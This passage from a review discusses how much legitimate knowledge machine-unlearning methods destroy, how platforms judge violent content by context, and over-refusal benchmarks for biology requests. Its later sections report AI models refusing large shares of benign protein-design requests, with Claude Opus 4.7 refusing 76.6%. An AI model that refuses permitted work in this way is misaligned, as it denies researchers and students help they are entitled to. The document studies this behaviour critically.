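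Language models show a similar pattern, though the evidence about its cause is weaker. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to forget sets of fifty Wikipedia passages. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained to forget by gradient ascent, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original level on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 times on unrelated subjects. Another method, NPO, caused far less forgetting and far less damage, but the three groups of passages ranked in the same order. In a multiple-choice test of Llama after gradient ascent, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten material, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on unrelated subjects.

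Su and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the originals rather than with retrained ones, so they could not separate collateral damage from changes that retraining would also cause. But leaving fifty passages out of the training of an 8-billion-parameter model would hardly affect its knowledge of unrelated subjects, so nearly all of the damage to that knowledge must come from the unlearning method. They also found that a developer can partly predict the damage before unlearning, mainly from how similar the texts to be forgotten are to the texts worth keeping.

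### Protecting the closest examples

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that divides the retain set into an adjacent set, which resembles the forget set, and a remote set, which doesn't, and treats the two differently. In one experiment, a classifier sorted the CIFAR-100 pictures into twenty broad groups, such as fish. The forget set was aquarium fish, the adjacent set was the four other kinds of fish, and the remote set was everything else.

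The first phase raises the error on aquarium fish while holding the error on the remote set at its original level. It leaves out the other fish, because training on them at the same time would pull the parameters in conflicting directions. As a result, the error on the other fish usually rises too.

The second phase repairs them. It calculates the step that would most improve the model on the other fish, then removes any part of it that would change the average error on aquarium fish or on the remote set. In the two-parameter example, the step that best restores the legitimate answer raises both a and b. Removing the part that would bring back the harmful answer leaves a step that raises only b. If the third answer also had to stay fixed, no part of the step would remain, so no repair would be possible.

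Cheng and colleagues found that holding the average error steady did not stop the model from beginning to recognise some aquarium fish again. Its errors on others grew, so the average stayed the same while accuracy rose. They therefore added a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of errors. To calculate it, they sort the errors from the end of the first phase and the current errors into separate lists from smallest to largest, match the lists in order, and average the squared differences. Without the penalty, accuracy on new pictures of aquarium fish rose above 14%.

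The table gives accuracy on new pictures, in percent. DELETE is an existing method that the researchers used for comparison.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Two-phase method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE removed nearly all fish, and a test on the remote set alone would have missed this. The two-phase method kept the other fish almost intact. But it doesn't meet the retain-only standard, because a classifier trained on the other four kinds would probably still recognise many aquarium fish as fish, much as the retain-only model recognised nearly half of the deleted couches. Cheng and colleagues aimed for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, which they consider appropriate for offensive or otherwise unwanted material.

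The repair was less complete in a test on text, which is closer to content policy. Cheng and colleagues trained a small text classifier on false labels that marked every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal, including toxic ones. They then tried to correct how it labeled the toxic sentences while preserving how it labeled the harmless ones about the same people. On new text, the share of toxic sentences that passed as normal fell from 78% to 14%, but the share of harmless sentences wrongly labeled toxic rose from 5% to 14%.

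The method also requires someone to identify the adjacent examples beforehand. For hazardous biology, these would include the vaccine papers that Li and colleagues' keyword rule excluded from their retain set. Cheng and colleagues tested only image classifiers and this one text classifier, and a model that writes free text has far more neighbouring abilities to list.

### Telling imprecision from shared content

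With a retain-only model for comparison, a developer can divide the total loss on a legitimate task into two parts:

original − unlearned = (original − retain-only) + (retain-only − unlearned).

The first bracket is what the model loses by never seeing the forget set, and it would lose as much even with perfect unlearning. The second bracket measures the method's imprecision. It includes the full 33 points by which gradient ascent fell below the retain-only model on the retained couches.

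Removing one subject from the training data can make a model worse at related subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained one model on all of Wikipedia and another without the articles labelled as biology, for the same number of steps. The second model had a higher error on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although they had not used an unlearning method. Its error was lower on history, culture and geography because it had spent more of its training on those subjects. The higher error in the related sciences must therefore come from the missing articles.

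Those articles could matter because medicine depends on biological ideas that a model learns mostly from biology articles, or simply because they contain medical facts. In the second case, dividing the data by passage instead of by article could save some of what was lost. Shilov and colleagues found a hint that some separation is possible. When they deleted the reserved part of the network, the model did worse on biology than one trained without any of the four sciences, but better on the three neighbouring sciences. The models again had 254 million parameters, and the researchers measured only prediction error, not whether the models could answer questions.

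Even without a retain-only model, a successful repair can show that the earlier loss was avoidable. For example, the two-phase method restored the model's knowledge of the other fish without bringing back its knowledge of aquarium fish. A failed repair shows much less, because a better method might still succeed.

Some loss is unavoidable because legitimate and harmful uses can depend on the same knowledge. A vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same explanation of how a virus enters human cells, so removing it from a model withholds it from both. The sharp fall in virology scores after RMU probably includes both this unavoidable loss and damage to separate, legitimate knowledge, since some exam questions overlap with the hazardous material and the retain set did little to protect the rest. Li and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, so the proportions are unknown.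 Measuring them would require training the same model without the forget papers and giving it the same virology exam.

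## How is the loss to legitimate knowledge measured, and how large is it?

When a developer removes hazardous knowledge from a language model, the model's score on a broad exam may fall by only one or two percentage points, even though the model loses nearly all its knowledge of the subject closest to the hazard. Both results come from the same 2024 experiment, so the measured loss depends heavily on the choice of exam.

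### A broad exam and the subjects nearest the hazard

The usual test of broad knowledge is MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. Li and colleagues tested three open models before and after applying RMU, their method of disrupting a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The models are now old, but the results include separate scores for the subjects most similar to the removed material. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

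| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
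| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

In virology, Zephyr fell to the level of guessing and Yi slightly below it. The raw scores understate the loss because a model that knows nothing still gets about 25%. Zephyr's score fell from 27.4 points above guessing to 0.9 points above, so it lost about 97% of the virology knowledge that the exam could detect. By the same calculation, it lost 50% in computer security, 11% in college biology and 3% across all subjects.

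For WMDP's hazardous biology questions, the calculation gives a loss of 84%, so the model lost more on an ordinary virology exam than on the test of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. The same happened with Yi. Mixtral lost less on virology (63%) than on the hazardous questions (82%). Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much".

This loss hardly changes the overall score, because virology is one of 57 subjects. If every subject counted equally, Zephyr's fall of 26.5 points in virology would lower the overall score by 26.5/57, or less than half a point. A developer who looked only at the overall score could erase a model's knowledge of a whole subject and mistake the change for noise.

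RMU did little damage outside the neighbouring subjects. Zephyr's score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn, stayed at 45.8%. They also used RMU to remove physics from a model and found little change in mathematics. But they had picked physics partly because it was fairly distinct from the rest of MMLU, so this result is weak evidence about subjects as closely related as hazardous and ordinary virology.

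Multiple-choice scores can also fail to reflect damage to a model's writing. SCRUB, an older unlearning method that Li and colleagues used for comparison, left Zephyr with 51.2% on MMLU, a loss of 6.9 points. Its score on a conversation test graded by GPT-4 fell from 7.33 to 1.43. The model could still pick out many correct answers but would have explained them poorly. RMU lowered the conversation score only to 7.10.

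### Leaving the closest subjects out of the exam

O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, also used MMLU but split it by subject. They used 53 subjects to measure knowledge outside biology, and the high-school and college biology questions to measure the ordinary biology that a model ought to keep. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because their questions overlap too much with WMDP.

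If a filtered model can't answer a virology question that is nearly the same as one in WMDP, the filter has done what it was supposed to do, so counting that failure as collateral loss would penalise the filter for working. But excluding the failure also leaves a medical student's loss out of the results, as happened with a taekwondo teacher's loss in the motion experiments.

The biology questions can show whether the filter also removed cell biology, evolution and basic genetics. This was a real danger because the filter removed millions of harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on general abilities as minor. But the questions don't test whether the model still knows what a nurse or a vaccine researcher needs to know about viruses. Studies of unlearning in image and text models found the most damage in the examples most similar to the forget set. If filtering behaves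 the same way, the loss is probably largest in the two missing subjects.

The overall MMLU score can't supply the missing information. The table gives percentages for models trained on unfiltered data and on four versions of the filtered data. The hazardous biology column uses the 868 WMDP questions that are harder to guess. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Filter in the first and second training phases | Hazardous biology | MMLU overall | LAMBADA |
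|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| Word list, then word list (strong) | 35.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Word list, then classifier (weak) | 34.0 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Classifier, then classifier | 35.3 | 43.9 | 51.8 |
| Classifier, then word list | 36.8 | 43.2 | 48.9 |

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter lowered it by 0.1. The weak filter also raised the LAMBADA score by seven points, and a model is unlikely to get better at finishing stories because it has read less about viruses. The runs must differ in other ways, such as in the documents that replaced the removed ones, or by chance. These causes, rather than the number of documents removed, may also explain differences of a point or two in MMLU.

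A large loss in virology would not be detectable in the overall score. If virology accuracy fell from 43% to the level of guessing, the overall score would drop by only about 0.3 points with subjects weighted equally, and the four filtered models already differ from one another by up to 1.7 points.

A separate virology score would have been especially informative because these are retain-only models, so any loss would come from the missing documents or from variation between runs. A biologist could then separate the questions that require knowledge of hazardous topics from those that any textbook covers. O'Brien and colleagues published both the filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can still run this test.

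### Questions that mix the two sides

An exam question normally belongs to one subject, but a user's question may involve both knowledge a developer wants to remove and knowledge they want to keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. The question fits neither a forget set nor a retain set, and it is unclear how an unlearned model should respond.

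Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called BLUR to study such cases on a large scale. They joined existing test questions in pairs, one from the forget side and one from the retain side. In one pair, a question about what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror comes before a question about a different series of novels. A model that has forgotten Harry Potter should still be able to answer the second question.

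Hu and colleagues compared the unlearned model's reply with the original model's answer to the harmless question alone. The score is the share of the original answer's words that reappear in the same order. In the Harry Potter test, a model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 0.31 on the harmless question alone, but only 0.14 when that question was paired with another. Scores also fell by half or more for the other methods, and in a similar test about famous people. They conclude that testing forgetting and retention separately makes unlearning look better than it is.

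The conclusion is probably right, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. A model that answers two questions at once may answer each more briefly or in different words, even if it has lost no knowledge. In one printed example, the original model worded a mathematical theorem quite differently when the question came in a pair. The published results don't include the original model's score on the paired questions, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from unlearning.

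Another test by Hu and colleagues avoids this problem because it barely changes the question. They replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. For example, one of the wrong answers to an algebra problem became the name of a viral protein. The correct answer stayed the same, and the new option should have been easy to rule out. Methods that work on a model's outputs, including gradient ascent, did about as well as before, but RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%.

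*RA²* reported a similar weakness when harmless prompts mentioned something close to the removed subject. Here a single technical term was enough to trigger it. The MMLU questions in the 2024 experiment rarely contained such terms, so the scores may not reflect this weakness.

### One concept, two purposes

Kale and Harris's ConceptGuard benchmark pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept, which goes further than joining unrelated questions. One cybersecurity pair consists of a harmful request for a program that steals personal data and a benign request for advice on protecting that data.

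Kale and Harris first trained each model on the answers to both benign and harmful requests, then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful answers. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded replies to benign requests for helpfulness and replies to harmful requests for harmfulness, both from 0 to 1. The benchmark's main score, contextual separation, is the average helpfulness grade minus the average harmfulness grade.

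A model would score 1 if it helped fully with every benign request and gave no help with harmful ones, and about 0 if it treated both kinds alike, whether it answered everything or nothing. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. SimNPO is a simplified relative of NPO, the method whose updates shrink as the model forgets. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted to make the unwanted words less likely.

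| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of answer | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Retain-only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU, the best of the four unlearning methods, scored 0.31 (0.52 for helpfulness minus 0.21 for harmfulness), half the retain-only model's score. The retain-only model was more helpful by 0.15 and less harmful by 0.16, so RMU both damaged legitimate use and left some harmful behaviour in place.

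Refusal training did better on this measure without trying to remove anything. Kale and Harris trained a model on the benign answers and on brief refusals of every harmful request. It was as harmless as the retain-only model but less helpful, scoring 0.48 against 0.67. They suggest that the model had begun to refuse some harmless requests that resembled harmful ones (over-refusal). They also warn that the comparison with unlearning is unequal, because the refusal model had extra training examples of exactly the behaviour under test, and the test doesn't check whether the model is still able to answer the harmful requests it refuses.

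A single separation score can hide very different losses. Gradient ascent made Llama nearly as harmless as refusal training did, but gave benign users less than half as much help. A model that scored 0.36 for help and 0.05 for harm would have the same separation as RMU, but would be much less useful to a teacher. Subtracting harm from help also gives them equal weight, a value judgement that seems more reasonable for spam than for serious fraud.

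RMU did better on larger models, with its separation rising from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 across three sizes of Qwen-2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Part of this increase came from the models themselves, because the original models' separation also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38. Kale and Harris trained a retain-only model only for the smallest Qwen, where it scored 0.56, so it isn't clear whether unlearning gets closer to the retain-only score as models grow.

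The loss also depends on the subject and the model. On the smallest Qwen, anonymity was among the best concepts for all four methods, while robotics and surveillance were among the worst. Automation was among the best for three methods on that model but among the worst for all four on Llama. So a robotics teacher couldn't predict the damage from knowing which method was used or from another model's results. Some of these rankings may be noise, since many concepts have few questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each experiment was run once or averaged over three runs.

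### What the paired test leaves out

ConceptGuard covers harms of moderate severity, such as fraud and disinformation, but not bioterrorism, so its scores don't measure how much a vaccine researcher would lose. They also don't cover the hardest dual-use requests, such as a security tester asking for a working attack to demonstrate a flaw. The benign questions lean towards defence and education, and a question about protecting data is easy to distinguish from one about stealing it.

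Language models wrote both sides of each pair, and GPT-5 wrote the test questions from the same answers used in training. The results therefore partly measure recall of those answers, and users' own questions would differ more from them. The grader is from the same model family as GPT-5, which also wrote the benign answers, so it might give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

The original Llama scored only 0.26 for helpfulness, which is odd for a model that answers everyday questions quite well. This may be because Kale and Harris cut off every reply after 375 tokens, and the grading rules reward complete answers. The benign training answers were 180 to 250 words long, so a model trained on them would learn to finish within the limit, while the original model may often have been cut off. If so, some of the apparent gain in helpfulness from training comes only from shorter answers,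 and RMU's score of 0.52 doesn't mean that it made Llama twice as useful.

The retain-only model also meets a weaker standard here than in the filtering experiments. It never trained on the benchmark's harmful answers, but Llama had already been trained on a large part of the web, including plenty about fraud. The score of 0.62 therefore shows that a model can learn the benign answers without picking up the harmful ones, but not what a model that had never learned about fraud would be like.

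### Blocking changes that affect benign requests

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) proposed a method designed to protect benign requests about dual-use concepts. The method finds the patterns of internal activity that benign requests produce and stops unlearning from changing how the model responds to those patterns.

A layer in a language model multiplies an incoming list of numbers by a matrix of parameters, W. Ordinary unlearning would replace W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the change that makes harmful text less likely. Ronchetti uses

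W_new = W + ΔW(I − VVᵀ).

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that give the main directions in which benign requests push the layer's input. Multiplying an input by VVᵀ gives the part that lies along those directions. Multiplying by I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, therefore removes this protected part before ΔW acts on the input.

Suppose the input has only two numbers and the protected direction is the first of them. A benign request produces (3, 0). The bracket turns this into (0, 0), so the unlearning change has no effect on it. A harmful request produces (3, 2), which becomes (0, 2), and ΔW can act on the 2. Another benign request might produce (3, 0.5). Part of it lies outside the protected direction, so the change would affect it a quarter as much as it affects the harmful request.

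To find the directions, Ronchetti ran four fifths of ConceptGuard's benign questions through each model and recorded the inputs to certain layers. The main experiments protect enough directions to account for 95% of the squared size of those inputs. This still leaves room for unlearning. In a trial with 100 benign questions, the protected directions took up on average only 8% of the dimensions in the layers that the method changes.

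Ronchetti trained four small models to assign lower probability to harmful text, in this case passages about hacking from Li and colleagues' cybersecurity forget set. He then gave the models the remaining fifth of the ConceptGuard pairs and counted how often they complied. The table shows the compliance percentages before and after training.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with benign requests | MMLU |
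|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 100 → 100 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 100 → 100 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 99.6 → 99.8 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 100 → 100 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

The method worked well on Qwen, much less well on Gemma and not at all on SmolLM3. Ronchetti plausibly suggests that the difference depends on how often a model already refused harmful requests. Qwen refused most of them, so making technical answers less likely would have made it refuse more often. SmolLM3 almost never refused, so a refusal was unlikely to replace a technical answer. This would also explain how training on hacking passages could affect replies to requests about other concepts, such as disinformation.

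On this account, the method mainly strengthens refusals and leaves the knowledge in place. Qwen's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, which supports this, and Ronchetti acknowledges that the hazardous facts are still largely in the model. Qwen's separation on these figures is 0.96, which isn't comparable with RMU's 0.31 because Ronchetti counted only whether a model complied, while Kale and Harris graded the quality of the help. Ronchetti did not test RMU or NPO for comparison.

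The perfect record on benign requests is weak evidence that the models kept their legitimate knowledge. Ronchetti calls the measure accuracy, but it counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a wrong or confused one. All four models complied with at least 99.6% of benign requests before unlearning, so they had almost no room to improve. A control version of Qwen without the projection also showed no loss on this measure, so the figures don't show that the projection protected anything.

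Measuring compliance with benign requests can miss large losses of knowledge. After unlearning, Granite complied with slightly more benign requests, but its MMLU score fell by 20 points, nearly three quarters of its lead over random guessing. One reason may be that the protected directions came from benign questions about 68 dual-use concepts, which don't cover most of what MMLU tests.

Protecting more directions recovered some of the loss. When Ronchetti raised the threshold from 95% to 99%, Granite's MMLU score after unlearning rose from 32.3% to 43.3%. But its score on the hazardous cybersecurity questions also rose, from 28.1% to 33.3%, compared with 38.4% in the original model. General knowledge fell in every setting where the hazardous score fell substantially.

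## How do content policies treat the same act in different settings, and how often do they err?

YouTube bans videos of brawls but allows boxing matches, although the punches may be identical. A content policy can separate the two because it applies to one video or one request at a time, and whoever enforces it can often see the gloves, the referee and the title. But people or automated filters have to judge each case, and both make mistakes. In a 2026 test of biology questions, three AI models refused more than half of the harmless requests.

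### Fights and combat sports on three platforms

The table compares three companies' rules on fighting. The rules come from YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies*, the guidelines in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), and the *Violence and Incitement* and *Violent and Graphic Content* policies of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

| Content | YouTube | TikTok | Meta |
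|---|---|---|---|
| Real fights | Bans street fights and attacks meant to shock or disgust, and brawls outside supervised sport | Limits fights that may injure someone to adults and doesn't recommend them; bans graphic violence | No rule on ordinary fights in these two policies; restricts footage of severe injury, brutality and violent death |
| Combat sports | Allows professional and professionally supervised events | Allows professional bouts, with a warning label | Allows milder threats, and admissions of all but the most severe violence, in contact sports |
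| Martial arts teaching | No specific rule | No specific rule; restricts risky activity by non-professionals | Allows weapons instruction for self-defence, including martial arts |
| Staged violence | Allows it if viewers can tell; may limit graphic scenes to adults | Allows it, but doesn't recommend graphic scenes | Limits fictional deaths and severe injuries to adults |
| Education and documentary | May allow banned footage if the video explains it | Allows reports on dangerous activities unless they enable copying | Allows threats that someone shares to condemn them or raise awareness |

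Meta judges violent footage mostly by visible injury. Footage of someone's broken, bleeding teeth gets a warning screen, with no exception for boxing. A kick to the head that leaves no mark would usually be acceptable under these two policies, whether it happened in a gym or a car park. Who posts the video also matters, because Meta removes admissions of serious violence, which include footage posted by the attacker or an associate but not by a bystander. Contact sports and self-defence are exempt from this rule.

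YouTube relies more on setting and intent, though its policy page isn't entirely consistent. The main list bans footage of street fights if the uploader intends to shock or disgust viewers. A separate list of examples bans brawls outside supervised sport and doesn't mention intent. A shopkeeper who posts a fight to warn the neighbourhood could therefore comply with the first rule but break the second.

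TikTok defines dangerous activity as risky behaviour by non-professionals, and it restricts videos of such activity even when the likely injuries are only bruises or small cuts. A video of two professional kickboxers can therefore reach a wider audience than one of two students kicking each other less hard.

An ordinary martial arts class fits none of these rules well. The students aren't professionals, and the class is supervised but isn't a sporting event. TikTok's exception for educational content doesn't cover videos that enable people to copy a dangerous activity, and martial arts lessons are meant to be copied. YouTube also bans fights involving minors, but may allow play fighting if viewers can see that it is play. A children's taekwondo tournament is neither a schoolyard fight nor play, and the policy doesn't specify which rule applies. A sensible reviewer would leave all these videos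 up, but would have to use common sense because the rules don't settle the question.

YouTube treats animation more leniently and generally doesn't remove dramatised violence that is obviously fictional, as in cartoons and video games. An animator who used a text-to-motion model to make a figure throw a punch could almost certainly publish the result there. De Matteis and colleagues were therefore trying to prevent something that YouTube permits. Their concern about robots still stands, because a platform's rules cover only what people watch.

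### What a reviewer can use

De Matteis and colleagues built their forget set with a word list that they could apply only to captions. YouTube's reviewers consider whether violence is the focus of a video, how long it lasts, whether the uploader has blurred it, and whether the title suggests an intent to shock. A documentary on self-defence might include five seconds of a real assault, but the same clip posted alone under the title "Watch this guy get beat-up!" would match one of YouTube's examples of banned content.

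A comment can also change how a platform treats footage. Meta puts a warning screen on videos of brutality against someone who is forcibly restrained, but removes them if the poster expresses pleasure at the suffering. It makes an exception for footage of self-defence.

Some platforms also take cultural context into account. YouTube considers whether violence is part of a religious or cultural practice, if the uploader explains this to viewers. TikTok allows spears and shields in ceremonies and festivals. *Human Motion Unlearning* made no such exception when labeling kung fu and taekwondo.

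In machine unlearning, a clip has to go into either the forget set or the retain set, but platforms have more options. TikTok can leave a video of a street fight online for adults without recommending it to anyone, and YouTube can limit a bloody film scene to adults. Platforms can also consider a user's record. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation, can close a channel after three strikes within 90 days, and may immediately close a channel that exists mainly to break a rule.

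### Purpose is easy to claim

Someone who wants to post footage of a beating can call it a self-defence lesson. To make this harder, YouTube requires the educational context for violent footage to appear in the video's images or sound, not just in its title or description. A dishonest uploader can still record a false narration, but that takes more effort than typing a false title. The rule also creates work for honest teachers, who could have a silent clip of a real attack removed even if they explained it carefully in the description.

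Under YouTube's guidance on educational, documentary, scientific and artistic exceptions, reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule, then check what context it contains and where. Supervised sport, such as a boxing match, doesn't break the rule on brawls, so it needs no exception. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, reports that the company added more detail about such exceptions to several other policies in December 2025, including those on dangerous content and child safety.

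TikTok holds advertisers to a stricter test. Under its *Violence and Dangerous Activities* policy, it may reject an advert for an extreme sport or stunt if the sporting context or professional nature is unclear.

Platforms also have to make these judgements about a very large number of posts. TikTok uses automated systems to check the keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio in posts before publication. The systems remove a post if they rate it as very likely to break a rule, and send other suspected violations to human moderators. Some recognise objects such as weapons. They could detect a sword in a video, but would need other clues to tell a fencing lesson from a threat.

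Developers who use unlearning have to separate harmful from legitimate uses once for each version of a model. A platform has to do so for every upload, so even a low error rate affects many people.

### Anthropic's rules for biology

A person's stated purpose is even harder to check when they type a biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company handles such questions in its model Claude Fable 5. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task or a harmful answer, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

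Anthropic's rules divide biology into four groups:

- clearly harmful requests, which the classifier blocks
- dual-use requests, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, which it also blocks
- requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary, which it blocks as a safety margin
- clearly harmless requests, which it allows

A lot of medical work is dual-use. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It restricts these subjects because its tests showed that the model could give a malicious user significant help that isn't available elsewhere.

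Anthropic restricts the public model largely by subject rather than by purpose, because skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A virologist gets the weaker model even if her purpose is legitimate, unless she applies for a version with fewer restrictions. For her, the result is similar to using a model whose forget set covered virology.

The classifier also depends on someone's labels. Anthropic wrote rules for what to allow and block, then used them to create the classifier's training examples. This resembles how other researchers built forget and retain sets, and it can go wrong in the same ways. But a classifier is much easier to correct. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier, without having to change the main model.

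### Tests of harmless requests

By 2024, researchers had two general tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, and among the 32 models tested on it, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

These tests cover many subjects and don't compare similar biology requests at different levels of risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests, each set asking for the same kind of work on three different proteins. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign request, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline request, and a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents in the dual-use request.

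In May 2026, they gave all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each. They also wrote 15 requests that a model should refuse, each with an explicitly harmful goal and no defensive or medical purpose. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of seven of the models refused. In the first three columns, refusals include answers that deflected the question.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Explicitly harmful |
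|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Newer versions have since replaced several of these models, so some of these rates are out of date. The rates varied widely, from Kimi, which refused nearly everything, to Mistral, which refused nearly nothing, even when requests were explicitly harmful. A low over-refusal rate is good only if the model also refuses harmful requests, since a model that never refuses can't over-refuse. The company's country made no detectable difference. Kimi and DeepSeek V3.2 both come from China, but DeepSeek V3.2 refused only 0.6% of the 141 requests.

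To measure how well each model distinguishes between the groups, Weidener and colleagues calculated

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused.

Grok scored highest, at 0.787 (0.817 − 0.030). Kimi refused far more requests but scored only 0.038, because it treated harmless and dual-use requests almost alike.

The score assumes that a model should refuse the dual-use requests, which is debatable. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that these requests have a legitimate research context. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be used to develop an antidote or a test for the toxin, so a model that refuses to design one may turn away researchers a government would want to help. Gemini's score depends heavily on whether designing a toxin binder counts as dangerous. It improves from 0.132 to 0.922 if the explicitly harmful requests replace the dual-use ones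 in the formula.

Whether it is a mistake to refuse the benign requests is also open to dispute. All the requests concern protein design or closely related work, and Anthropic lists molecular design among the dual-use subjects it restricts in Fable 5. Under that policy, a block on designing a binder for a human protein would be intentional, but Weidener and colleagues would count it as a mistake. The 76.6% for Opus 4.7 therefore measures how often it refused this kind of request from researchers, not how often it would refuse a patient or a biology student.

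The refusals also depended on what the user wanted to do with a protein. For human proteins, the four Anthropic models in the test refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 33.9% of requests to design a binder and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For the borderline proteins, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and all requests for other kinds of work. A forget set that sorts proteins by organism can't distinguish between these tasks. Treating them differently is reasonable if a design is easier to misuse than an analysis, although Weidener and colleagues can't rule out that particular words triggered the refusals.

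Some models gave partial help instead. Gemini refused only 17.0% of dual-use requests outright or by deflection, but gave incomplete or qualified answers to another 64.3%. This could be a good compromise if the model leaves out the dangerous details and keeps the rest, but it could also add a warning and still include those details. The refusal rate doesn't show which happened, so someone would have to read the answers.

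Anthropic's Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of benign requests and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, while both refused every dual-use request. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the change hurt legitimate users without improving safety. The harm to legitimate users is well supported, since Opus 4.7 refused 21 more of the 47 benign requests and didn't accept any that Opus 4.6 had refused. The lack of safety improvement is harder to establish with this test, because a safety margin is meant to catch people who disguise a dangerous request as a harmless one, and none of these requests was a disguised attack.

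Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues suggest that a separate filter may have produced many of them, using a few standard messages. They tested the service that customers use, so the results don't show whether the models themselves would have refused.

The instructions that accompany a request can greatly change how often a model refuses. Every model in the main test received a short message describing it as a helpful research assistant for computational biology. In a smaller test, Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative messages on five models. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. Those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, although all three had refused almost nothing in the main test. A model this sensitive to its instructions can adapt to a legitimate setting,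 but a false description of the setting would probably affect it too.

Researchers increasingly use language models to run several protein-design programs in sequence, and a refusal at one step stops the whole process. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three of six models refused every protein-design task.

### Errors in Fable 5's biology filter

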